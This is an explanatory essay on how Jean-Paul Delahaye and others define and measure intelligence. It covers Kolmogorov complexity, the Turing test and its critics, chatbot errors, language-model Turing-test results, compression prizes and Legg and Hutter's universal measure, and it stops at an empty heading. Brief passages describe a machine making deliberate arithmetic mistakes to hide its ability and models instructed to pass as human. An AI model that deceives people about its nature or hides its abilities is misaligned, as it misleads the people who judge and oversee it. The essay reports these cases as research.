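# Jean-Paul Delahaye on defining and measuring intelligence

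## Delahaye, his readers and the idea of program length

Jean-Paul Delahaye (born 1952) is a French mathematician and computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Lille and a researcher at CRIStAL, a computer science laboratory there. He took two doctorates in mathematics, in 1979 and 1982, then moved to computing and worked on logic programming, bioinformatics and the computational theory of games. The French public knows him for "Logique & calcul" (Logic and calculation), his column in *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. In a 2015 interview, *Conclusion : bon, concrètement comment aller de l'avant en médiation ?*, he recalled sending the magazine an article in October 1990, when he knew nobody there. It appeared in January 1991 after some reworking. He wrote every three months at first, then every two, and monthly from 1998. Also in 1998, the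 Société mathématique de France gave him its d'Alembert prize for his popular writing, especially a book on π.

His readers are mostly people without specialist training, but he also writes for researchers in other disciplines because extreme specialisation worries him. He teaches by example and avoids subjects that would need a formula every other line. The column has also changed his research. Delahaye first learned about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, while preparing a popular article, and by 2015 it was his main research subject. He has long been interested in intelligence too, and published *L'Intelligence et le calcul* (Intelligence and calculation) in 2002.

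In January 1998 Delahaye invited his readers to take seriously the hypothesis that we are computers. *Le monde des machines* (Delahaye, 1998) opens with a fable set a century later. A Mr Martin already has an artificial heart, lung and limbs when a laboratory test indicates that his brain is failing too. His doctor measures the state of the brain and reprograms an equivalent, neuron by neuron, in a computer that fits inside Martin's plastic skull. Martin wakes up, notices no major change and goes home to his family. Then the hospital discovers that the test was wrong and the old brain is healthy. The doctor puts it into an identical artificial body, and a second Mr Martin walks home and finds his double there.

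Delahaye took the hypothesis from Bruno Marchal, a researcher in Brussels who had spent about ten years on its consequences. Marchal's digital mechanism is the idea that a sufficiently precise description of a human being captures that person's whole mental identity, and that a machine of the same type as present computers could run it. The argument also depends on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the abstract organisation of its neurons and signals, whatever material carries them. Delahaye compares a mind to a program that computes prime numbers, which performs the same calculation on a thousand different machines even though the events inside each one differ. He is warmer towards functionalism than towards digital mechanism, which he calls far from proven. Tying thought to the particular chemistry of human cells would, he writes, be a return to the vitalism of earlier centuries.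 Marchal also reaches much stranger conclusions, including that minds exist as arithmetical objects without any physical support, which Delahaye reports as Marchal's.

According to functionalism, thinking depends on how a system is organised, so deciding whether a particular machine is intelligent requires examining it and knowing what to look for. If thinking required living neurons, every computer could be ruled out without examination.

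### Two ways to a definition

The fable avoids that last difficulty. If Mr Martin was intelligent before the operation, a faithful copy of his brain is intelligent too, so the doctor never has to say what intelligence is. But engineers do not build machines by copying brains. In *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, Delahaye (2024) explained large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) and asked whether machines had at last acquired broad intelligence, and whether the secret of intelligence might be hidden in them. He also called these models black boxes, programs whose complete and exact working no human understands. An observer who cannot argue from a machine's resemblance to a brain, or from an understanding of how it works, needs to define intelligence before claiming to measure it.

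Intelligence had no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) begin *Universal Intelligence* by saying that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", a problem they consider especially acute for artificial systems that differ significantly from humans.

One approach is to compare the machine with a human. In the Turing test, a judge converses with both by text and tries to tell which is which. The other approach is to define intelligence without reference to humans, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do with universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments. The French magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) presented both approaches and quoted a remark that surprisingly few people had tried to define machine intelligence.

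The second approach needs a measure that does not depend on human habits or biology, and Delahaye believes that mathematics has such measures. In *Membres d'honneur 2019*, a speech of thanks to the French computing society, Delahaye (2019) gave the example that beings in a parallel universe who have to sort things will find the same results about sorting as we have. He said the same of our conception of information, complexity and computation. He did not list intelligence, and much of the dispute is about whether it belongs on that list. The attempts to add it use program length.

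### The shortest program

Delahaye (2013), in *Mesurer la complexité des objets numériques*, arrives at program length by testing simpler measures of complexity on cases where the answer is clear. File size fails because an all-white image takes up as much memory as a landscape with the same number of pixels. Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each symbol occurs, correctly gives the white image zero. But it doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so a picture with one black half and one white half scores the same as a random scatter of black and white pixels in equal numbers. Counting the different blocks of digits in a sequence takes order into account, but it rates 0123456789101112…, which Champernowne introduced in 1933, as complex as a sequence can be, although anyone who sees the beginning can continue it.

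All three go wrong because a short recipe can generate a long and varied object. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure in 1965 that accounts for this, and Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at nearly equivalent ones at about the same time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Defining it for strings of 0s and 1s is enough, because computers store texts, pictures and programs in that form.

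Delahaye (2003), in *La complexité mesurée*, compares three strings of a million bits. The first is all zeros. A program that amounts to "for i from 1 to 1,000,000, print 0" produces it, so K(x) is a few dozen bits.

The second string is the first million binary digits of π. These digits look random and pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can compute them from one of the many known series that converge to π. Delahaye's 2013 article includes such a program, written by Jeremy Gibbons in Haskell. It is 200 characters long and keeps producing digits until memory runs out. Delahaye puts the complexity of even a billion binary digits of π below 2,000 bits.

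The third string records a million tosses of a fair coin, and its K(x) is almost certainly close to a million. It cannot be much higher, since a program can always contain the whole string and an instruction to print it. It is unlikely to be much lower, because there are too few short programs. There are at most 2^k programs of length k, and adding up the shorter lengths gives fewer than 2^k programs below k bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^999,990 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits have a complexity below 999,990. That is fewer than one in 1,024. For a complexity below 999,980, it is fewer than one in 2^20, or about a million. In general, fewer than one string in 2^m has a program more than m bits shorter than the string itself.

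A string can also be partly ordered and partly random. Delahaye takes 500 million coin tosses and writes each bit twice, which gives a string of a billion bits with a complexity of about 500 million. A program can store the original tosses and print each one twice. A much shorter program cannot exist, because a small change would make it print only every other bit. It would then produce the original tosses, which are random and so cannot be compressed that much.

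Pure disorder scores highest on this measure, as it should if complexity means the amount of information that resists compression. But people who call a living cell complex mean something else, and for that sense Delahaye prefers Charles Bennett's logical depth, which measures a program's running time.

### The choice of machine

The shortest program in Java need not have the same length as the shortest in Pascal, so K(x) depends on the language, or equivalently on the reference machine, in which one counts. The dependence has a limit as long as the reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Delahaye states the result, known as the invariance theorem, as follows. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

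|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| < C.

The constant depends on U and V but not on x. For example, a Java interpreter written in Pascal can be combined with any Java program to make a Pascal program with the same output. The shortest Pascal program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program for x by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. A Pascal interpreter written in Java gives the limit in the other direction.

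Delahaye regards this theorem as essential. He explains that before computability theory, mathematicians could not use the idea that simple things have short definitions, because the length of a definition depended on the formal language, and not even a constant bounded the difference in length.

The constant in the theorem can be large, though. One could design a universal machine with an extra instruction that prints a particular string of a million coin tosses. On that machine the string has a complexity of only a few bits, so the constant that separates the machine from an ordinary one is about a million. Delahaye allows for such cases, since he says the values will be very nearly the same provided the string is long enough. For short strings, or for two strings whose complexities are close, which one counts as simpler can depend on the machine.

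### Why there are only upper bounds

A harder limit is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. The standard proof is by contradiction. Suppose that such a program exists and is 10,000 bits long. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, use the first program to compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would consist of the first program and a few extra lines, perhaps 11,000 bits in all. But by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string, so the first program cannot exist. If the first program were longer than 10,000 bits, the same argument would work with a higher threshold.

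Delahaye's 2003 article connects this with logical undecidability, which Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. A given mathematical theory can establish K for only a few strings, and for none beyond a certain length. Delahaye also gives a simpler reason, which is that an object that looks random can contain structure nobody notices at first.

In *Le monde des machines* Delahaye describes Marchal's universal deployer, a program that runs every possible program by turns: the first for one second, then the first and second for a second each, then the first three, and so on for ever. Anyone watching for x would eventually find the shortest program that prints it. But there is no general way to know that a program found this way is the shortest, because a shorter one may still be running and may yet print x.

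So in practice researchers work with upper bounds, which they usually get from lossless compression. This rewrites data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program for x, so K(x) cannot be greater than their combined length. Formats that discard detail to save space do not give such a bound, because they cannot restore the original exactly.

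The quality of the bound depends on which regularities the compressor can detect. Delahaye illustrates the method with two paintings by Piet Mondrian, a windmill of 1908 and one of the spare compositions that made him famous. When compressed, the later picture takes a sixth as many bits as the windmill, and Delahaye concludes that the complexity of Mondrian's work fell as it evolved. The small file shows that the later picture is simple, but the larger file is weaker evidence that the windmill is complex, because a better compressor might shrink it further. An ordinary compressor cannot shorten the million binary digits of π, so it produces a file of about a million bits, more than five hundred times their true complexity.

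Rough bounds have still been useful. Researchers have used compressors to classify languages and pieces of music, reconstruct evolutionary trees and detect spam. Delahaye, in passing, calls compression algorithms "de petites machines intelligentes" (little intelligent machines) that look for regularities.

### Simplicity as program length

Scientists often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should keep the simplest theory compatible with the observed facts. Delahaye argues that Kolmogorov complexity gives a definite meaning to simplicity, which has always seemed a matter of taste. By this definition, the simplest theory is the one that corresponds to the shortest program that reproduces the data. He attributes the wider view of science as an algorithmic version of the razor to Walter Kirchherr, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, and says only that one can defend the idea that science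 works this way.

Suppose somebody receives the million binary digits of π without being told what they are. A program that stores and prints the digits reproduces the data perfectly, and so does a program that computes π. By Occam's razor, the second is better because it is hundreds of times shorter. The limits on K also apply to theories. Which of two theories of similar length is shorter may depend on the reference machine, and in general nobody can prove that no shorter theory exists. If the million bits came from coin tosses, a search for a much shorter program will almost certainly fail, since the shortest program is then little more than a copy of the data.

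## The Turing test and what conversation can show

Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence relies on a person's judgement, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, introduced fifteen years later, depends only on an object and a reference machine. In Turing's test, the judge sees the words a program produces but not the program itself.

### Turing's game

Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, described his game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and he wanted to replace it with a more precise one. At first, the game has a man and a woman answer questions from an interrogator, who sits in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Their answers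 are typed so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice or handwriting. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

Later writers usually simplify this to what people now call the Turing test, in which the two players are a person and a machine. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. The interrogator can ask about any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem.

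He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the prediction and still be noticeably easier to spot than a perfect imitation. Many people have since treated fooling 30 per cent of interrogators as the pass mark, but Turing offered the figure as a prediction and did not say how many games a fair trial would need.

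### From passing to being intelligent

French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, gives the usual rule: if the interrogator cannot distinguish the computer from the person, the computer counts as intelligent. Written out in full, the argument needs two further assumptions:

1. Interrogators who may ask anything cannot reliably tell this machine from a person.
2. A machine can achieve this only if it can respond sensibly to whatever people say to it.
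3. Anything that can respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent.
4. Therefore this machine is intelligent.

René Descartes held something close to the third statement in the seventeenth century. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, but not one that gave a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, "as the dullest of men can do". He argued that reason works in every situation, while a machine would need a separate arrangement of its parts for each. Descartes was confident that no machine could think, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that his reasoning would have obliged him to treat a machine that conversed well as evidence that he was wrong.

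In the strict version of the argument, passing the test guarantees intelligence, while in the modest version it only gives good reason to believe that intelligence is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes only the modest version to Turing. Some well-known objections refute the strict version but are much weaker against the modest one.

### Sensible answers without understanding

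The American philosopher John Searle attacked the third statement in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the symbols that the book prescribes and passes them back. If the book is good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room would pass a Turing test in Chinese. But Searle understands none of the conversation. A computer running the same rules as a program also only matches shapes, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

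Many critics reply that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and written notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and leave the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that if somebody asked this man in Chinese about his childhood, he might tell a story that he wouldn't recognise in English. They take this to mean that two minds are using one brain. Searle thinks this is absurd, but a functionalist can accept it, because functionalism doesn't require each mind to have its own body.

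The room in Searle's Chinese room argument answers competently whether or not it understands the conversation. A reader who takes intelligence to be the ability to deal with problems can therefore agree with Searle that the room understands nothing and still call it intelligent. His argument is a stronger objection if intelligence includes understanding what one is talking about.

Turing had already answered a similar objection, that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. He replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. *L'humain est-il une machine* (2015) makes the same point about everyday life, where we take it for granted that the people we meet are human, although we know them only through a limited version of the Turing test. The test conversation can also turn to emotions and self-awareness,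 so a machine that passes must at least be able to imitate introspection and describe subjective experience coherently. The comparison with other people is inexact, however, because we also know that they have brains like ours, and we have no such evidence about a machine.

Ned Block, another American philosopher, raised an objection in 1981 that does not depend on understanding or feeling. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Their machine looks for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster because it only looks things up.

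Nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation has only 300 words, with just two sensible choices for each word, there are 2^300 possible conversations, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. This helps the modest version of the argument but not the strict one, because Block needs only the logical possibility of a machine that passes without intelligence. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2007 that a machine of any realistic size could not pass by storing the answers. It would need a program enormously shorter than the list of conversations, a requirement that Kolmogorov complexity can make precise. But this reply depends on the size of the machine, which an interrogator cannot learn from the conversation.

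### Passing by evasion

The second statement, that only a machine capable of sensible conversation could pass, is easier to check by experiment. Turing's own paper gives reason to doubt it. In one of his imaginary exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621 instead of 105721. Whether or not Turing intended that error, he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away, so the game rewards a machine for hiding an ability.

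The Turing test may also reward a machine for hiding its lack of intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA picked out key words and turned people's statements into questions, and some users took it for an intelligent partner. Defenders of the test reply that those users were not on their guard. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine, and the machine has to withstand repeated questioning.

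In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, judges knew they might be talking to a program. The first winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so judges could not easily count an irrelevant answer against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the entrants came nowhere near Turing's standard, and judges could expose all of them with fairly unsubtle questions. Leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment. The organisers gave a minor prize to the best program each year, so entrants could try to beat each other with tricks that would never lead to a machine capable of passing the Turing test.

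In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. Its developers had given it the character of a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa writing in a second language. Ten of the thirty judges took it for human after five-minute conversations. The organisers compared this 33 per cent with the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast.

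With so few judges, the margin means little. If the program's true success rate had been one in four, it would still have convinced ten or more judges out of thirty about one time in five. The character matters more, because a judge who expects a child with imperfect English will forgive ignorance, odd grammar and abrupt changes of subject. Goostman's success is good evidence against the second statement, at least for short conversations with lenient judges. *Human Robots, Are You Real Then?* more generally rejects claims that programs have passed the test, arguing that really communicating with robots remains difficult.

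A longer test with expert judges would be much harder to pass in this way, but the verdict would then depend on who the judges are and how long they have. Turing specified these only in his forecast, which mentions an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning.

### Intelligence that would fail

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the test is also too narrow. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that something can fly if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test because it detects only flight like a seagull's. French thought the Turing test similarly detects only thinking like a human being's.

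French also described questions that would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. People recognise the word "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread", because experience has linked the two. An interrogator could measure many such effects in a group of people beforehand and then look for them in both players. The interrogator could also ask the players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. The answer can't be looked up, but people's ratings would tend to agree because they draw on the same associations with sounds, food and advertising. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass.

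The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the charge of narrowness beside the point, because Turing said only that success is a good reason to believe in intelligence, not that failure is a reason to deny it. The reply correctly defends the four-step argument, which does not cover machines that fail. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine with moral objections to lying, which would lose as soon as somebody asked it whether it was a machine.

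But on this reply, failing the test shows nothing about a machine's intelligence, so the test cannot rank two machines that both fail, or measure intelligence in a system very unlike us. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treat the standard test as one case of comparing a subject with a reference, in this case a human, and consider what a test with another reference would be like. French himself came to recommend building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

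Even so, the Turing test long dominated the subject. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) found that few researchers knew of alternatives to it and its many variants.

### Delahaye's questions to the chatbots

In 2023 Delahaye put questions to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and other chatbots, and he published a selection of the exchanges with his comments in his January 2024 column. The column does not mention the Turing test. He knew he was talking to machines, and he had no human player to compare them with. But the exchanges show which questions would have revealed that year's chatbots as machines, so they help show how demanding an interrogator's questions need to be.

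Delahaye first explains how a language model produces its answers. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The cat is playing with a", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. In his illustration, "ball" gets 50 per cent, "mouse" 33 per cent and "rocket" 0.2 per cent. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The text also includes instructions, hidden from the user, about the sort of reply the company wants. The company has also adjusted the model to reflect how human raters ranked earlier answers. He finds that this makes the tone kindly and bland, like that of a cautious politician.

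Many of the replies impressed Delahaye. The chatbots wrote a passable story about a woman, a cat and an aeroplane, and gave a good account of whether bitcoin is money. They were poor at jokes. He asked dozens of times for one about a horse and a duck and never got a funny one. They did worse at elementary mathematics. One chatbot said that 3 to the power 10 is even. It correctly wrote the number as ten 3s multiplied together and stated that a product of odd numbers is odd, but then argued that an even exponent gives an even result. Delahaye calls this exactly the type of answer that can deceive from a distance and is completely absurd. When he asked for the prime numbers between 100 and 200 that are multiples of 3, a chatbot offered 101, which is not a multiple of 3. No such primes exist, because the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself.

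Delahaye's most revealing example is a puzzle he gave the chatbot in two wordings. If Alain arrives before Bernard, and Claire arrives before Bernard, does it follow that Alain arrives before Claire? The chatbot correctly said no. In the other version, the second clause says that Bernard arrives after Claire, which means the same thing, but the chatbot answered yes and offered a diagram as proof. An interrogator who asked only the first version could form a very favourable impression of the chatbot.

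Interrogators can also be generous. Delahaye asked whether a feather pillow or a steel cube of the same weight would land first if dropped from the tenth floor. He quotes the answer that they would land together, because all objects fall equally fast without air resistance. He rates this answer as good, along with further explanations that he leaves out, although the cube would land first in real air.

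He concluded that these chatbots were unsuited to logical reasoning and mathematics, which was fair given what he had seen but is no longer true of the best systems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In the later *IA connexionniste et IA symbolique*, Delahaye (2025) attributes most recent progress to connectionism, the approach based on neural networks. He also finds that symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules and symbols, still has strengths that are bringing it back.

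### Language without thought, and dreams

In the 2024 column, Delahaye also reports an opinion that contradicts Descartes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was directing AI research at Meta at the time, said on French radio that people automatically attribute intelligence to anything that speaks, and that this is a mistake because one can handle language without thinking. He said that language models make up for weak reasoning with knowledge accumulated from the web, and that they learn only from text, whereas most human knowledge is not linguistic. According to Delahaye, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 600 billion words, while a person encounters at most two billion in a lifetime.

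Delahaye calls this view reassuring, and notes that it fits the communication policy of LeCun's employer and that not all researchers share it. That is a reason to consult other experts, but it does not address LeCun's argument. The puzzle about Alain and Claire somewhat supports his argument, since a system that reasoned about the order of arrival should not have changed its answer when the wording changed. The puzzle also supports the Turing test, because Delahaye found the weakness through conversation alone. If LeCun is right that fluency can hide poor reasoning, an interrogator should ask questions that a system cannot answer through fluency alone.

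Delahaye ends with a more sympathetic comparison, between language models and the dreaming brain. He woke one morning, still half in a dream, and wondered how his brain could produce such astonishing stories when he is hardly that inventive awake. He suggests that the brain might contain something like a language model's probability function, which takes each mental context and supplies a possible continuation, second by second. He offers this as a question and calls the similarities hypothetical. If he is right, people also think by producing one plausible step after another, though not when they check a proof. The chatbot's answer about 3 to the power 10 is somewhat like a dream, because each sentence follows plausibly from the last but the answer as a whole contradicts itself.

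### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-player game with language models and published the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to choose the human. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with two separate groups, students at their university and people recruited online. Some of the models were given instructions, hidden from the interrogators, to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

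| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, interrogators judged it to be the human significantly more often than they did the real person. This result is far stronger than Goostman's and exceeds what Turing forecast. Even without the character, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the forecast, since interrogators identified them correctly less than 70 per cent of the time. That threshold is low, as ELIZA, a 1966 program with no understanding of conversation, missed it by only seven points.

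The same model gained 37 points from a change in its instructions. Its knowledge and its ability to reason stayed the same, so the extra points measure how well it played a part. Many interrogators also spent their five minutes on small talk about daily life, which gives a language model little chance to make the kind of mistake Delahaye found.

At least for short tests, the results count against French's prediction that only something with human experience could pass, because these models had learned from text and had no such experience. The results do not show how the models would do against French's own questions. An interrogator using those questions needs measurements taken in advance from a group of people, but the students and online recruits who acted as interrogators had only their impressions of two conversations.

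## Intelligence as prediction, compression and success across environments

An interrogator's impression of a conversation is hard to turn into a number, but anyone can score a language model's predictions exactly, using the probability it gave to each word before that word appeared. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, so some researchers have proposed compression as a measure of intelligence.

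### Why predicting is compressing

An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol that the predictor gave probability p. In Delahaye's example of the playing cat, "ball" has a probability of 50 per cent, so it takes one bit. "Mouse", at 33 per cent, takes about 1.6 bits, and "rocket", at 0.2 per cent, takes about nine. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip* that doubling the probability of the word that comes next saves one bit. The total number of bits for a whole text is the ideal length of the compressed file. It is also the cross-entropy, the error that engineers usually try to reduce when they train a language model.

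Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to produce a file of nearly the ideal length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. If the next word is "ball", with a probability of 1/2, the encoder keeps the half assigned to "ball", divides that half among the possible words after it, and so on. If the second word has a probability of 1/4, the remaining interval has width 1/8, and specifying a number inside it takes about three bits. The decoder runs the same predictor, so it can make the same divisions and recover the words from the number. A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If it would use one bit for one continuation and three bits for another, it is in effect treating the first as four times as likely.

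Delahaye writes in the same column that a model's parameters compress and store the information in its training texts. This is compression in a loose sense, because the parameters alone can't restore the texts exactly. A lossless file would also need the bits that correct the model wherever it predicted badly.

Twenty years earlier, Delahaye had explained in *Classer musiques, langues, images, textes et génomes* (2004) how lossless compressors can measure what two files have in common. Let c(A) be the compressed size of file A, and c(AB) the size of A and B compressed together. Compressing them together saves c(A) + c(B) − c(AB), which estimates the information they share. Two texts in the same language should give a larger saving than two in unrelated languages, because the compressor can use patterns from the first to predict the second.

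### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that uses every possible program. Choosing a program by tossing a coin for each of its bits produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n. The algorithmic probability of an object is the probability that a program chosen this way outputs it. To predict the next symbol of a sequence, Solomonoff's method keeps all the programs whose output agrees with the sequence so far, gives each n-bit program a weight of 2^−n, and adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible next symbol.

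Suppose that only two programs fit the data, one of 100 bits that continues with 0 and one of 110 bits that continues with 1. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. This favours the simpler explanation, in line with Occam's razor, but keeps the other in case later data support it.

Legg and Hutter use an ordinary test question to show that people reason in a similar way. Almost everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. The expected answer is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

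If a computable rule generates the data, even one that involves chance, Solomonoff's predictions approach the true probabilities. The total expected error over an endless sequence stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for the rule. A poor choice of reference machine therefore adds only a limited amount of error. But no computer can carry out the method in full, for much the same reason that none can compute K, so practical predictors can at best approximate it.

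### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 2006 Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing a sample of English Wikipedia. He justifies the contest by saying that intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers". Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, traces the idea for the contest to Solomonoff's method and says the original fund was €50,000, for a file of 100 megabytes. The fund is now €500,000 and the file, enwik9, is a gigabyte.

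The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program, so nobody can win by storing the Wikipedia text in the decompressor. Programs must finish within about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine, using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. A new record must be at least 1 per cent smaller than the previous one, and the winner receives a share of the fund equal to the percentage improvement.

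In mid-2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. That is about a ninth of the original size, and the next winner would have to get below 109,685,197 bytes. The program accounts for only 441,463 bytes of the record total, according to Bowery's (2024) *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*.

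Much more computing power gives a smaller file. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on the same gigabyte but offers no money, and accepts programs that exceed the prize's limits. In September 2026 Tommy He submitted tufazip, which reached 105,388,353 bytes. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 163 million parameters. Sending that many parameters with the file would add more bytes than they save, so the file includes only a 4.33-megabyte starting model, and the network keeps learning as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same learning and arrives at the same parameters. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, that this takes two Nvidia B200 processors about a week. By then a dozen compressors that combine several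 methods had smaller totals.

Some evidence links compression to broader ability. Tommy He cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models that compress outside texts better also tend to have higher average scores on other benchmarks. But the study compared only language models, so it doesn't show that a specialised compressor with a good score on enwik9 could do anything else, and the prize's rules allow programs that work only on that file.

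The rules also exclude most systems that people now call intelligent. Even at one bit per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up more than twenty times as much space as enwik9. The prize therefore rewards what a small program can learn from one gigabyte, but does not reward knowledge that takes up more space than it saves unless it is used to compress many texts.

It is also debatable whose intelligence a record measures. A commenter on Hacker News argued that applying a compression algorithm is the easy part, and that inventing it is the proof of intelligence. Delahaye similarly remarks that the artificial intelligence of chatbots owes a great deal to human intelligence, meaning the texts people wrote and the hundreds of thousands of hours they spent adjusting the models.

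### Legg and Hutter's measure

A compressor can predict the next word of Wikipedia, but its prediction does not change that word. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that also covers action. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This account of universal intelligence is based on their work, not Delahaye's. His 2024 column does not mention the measure.

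The agent, written π, chooses the actions and may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment, written μ, returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess. Prediction is a special case of the framework, in which guesses earn rewards when correct but don't otherwise affect the environment.

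Legg and Hutter use rewards because a general test can't assume that the agent understands instructions. Experimenters who test animals have the same difficulty, and use food as the reward.

Scoring an agent in a single environment requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. One could discount later rewards, but the ranking would then depend on the discount rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's score V(π, μ) is its expected total reward, so it is also at most 1.

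They then add up the scores over all computable environments. These include games of chance, because a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

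The sum runs over every environment μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. If one environment's shortest program is one bit shorter than another's, the first environment gets twice the weight. The programs run on a reference machine where no valid program is the beginning of another. This keeps the total of the weights, and therefore Υ, from exceeding 1.

The result is a matter of degree, unlike the verdict of a Turing test, and it doesn't depend on comparison with a group, as an IQ does. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the top score. It weights its hypotheses about the environment by Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

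A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. Deep Blue does extremely well in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

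### A worked example

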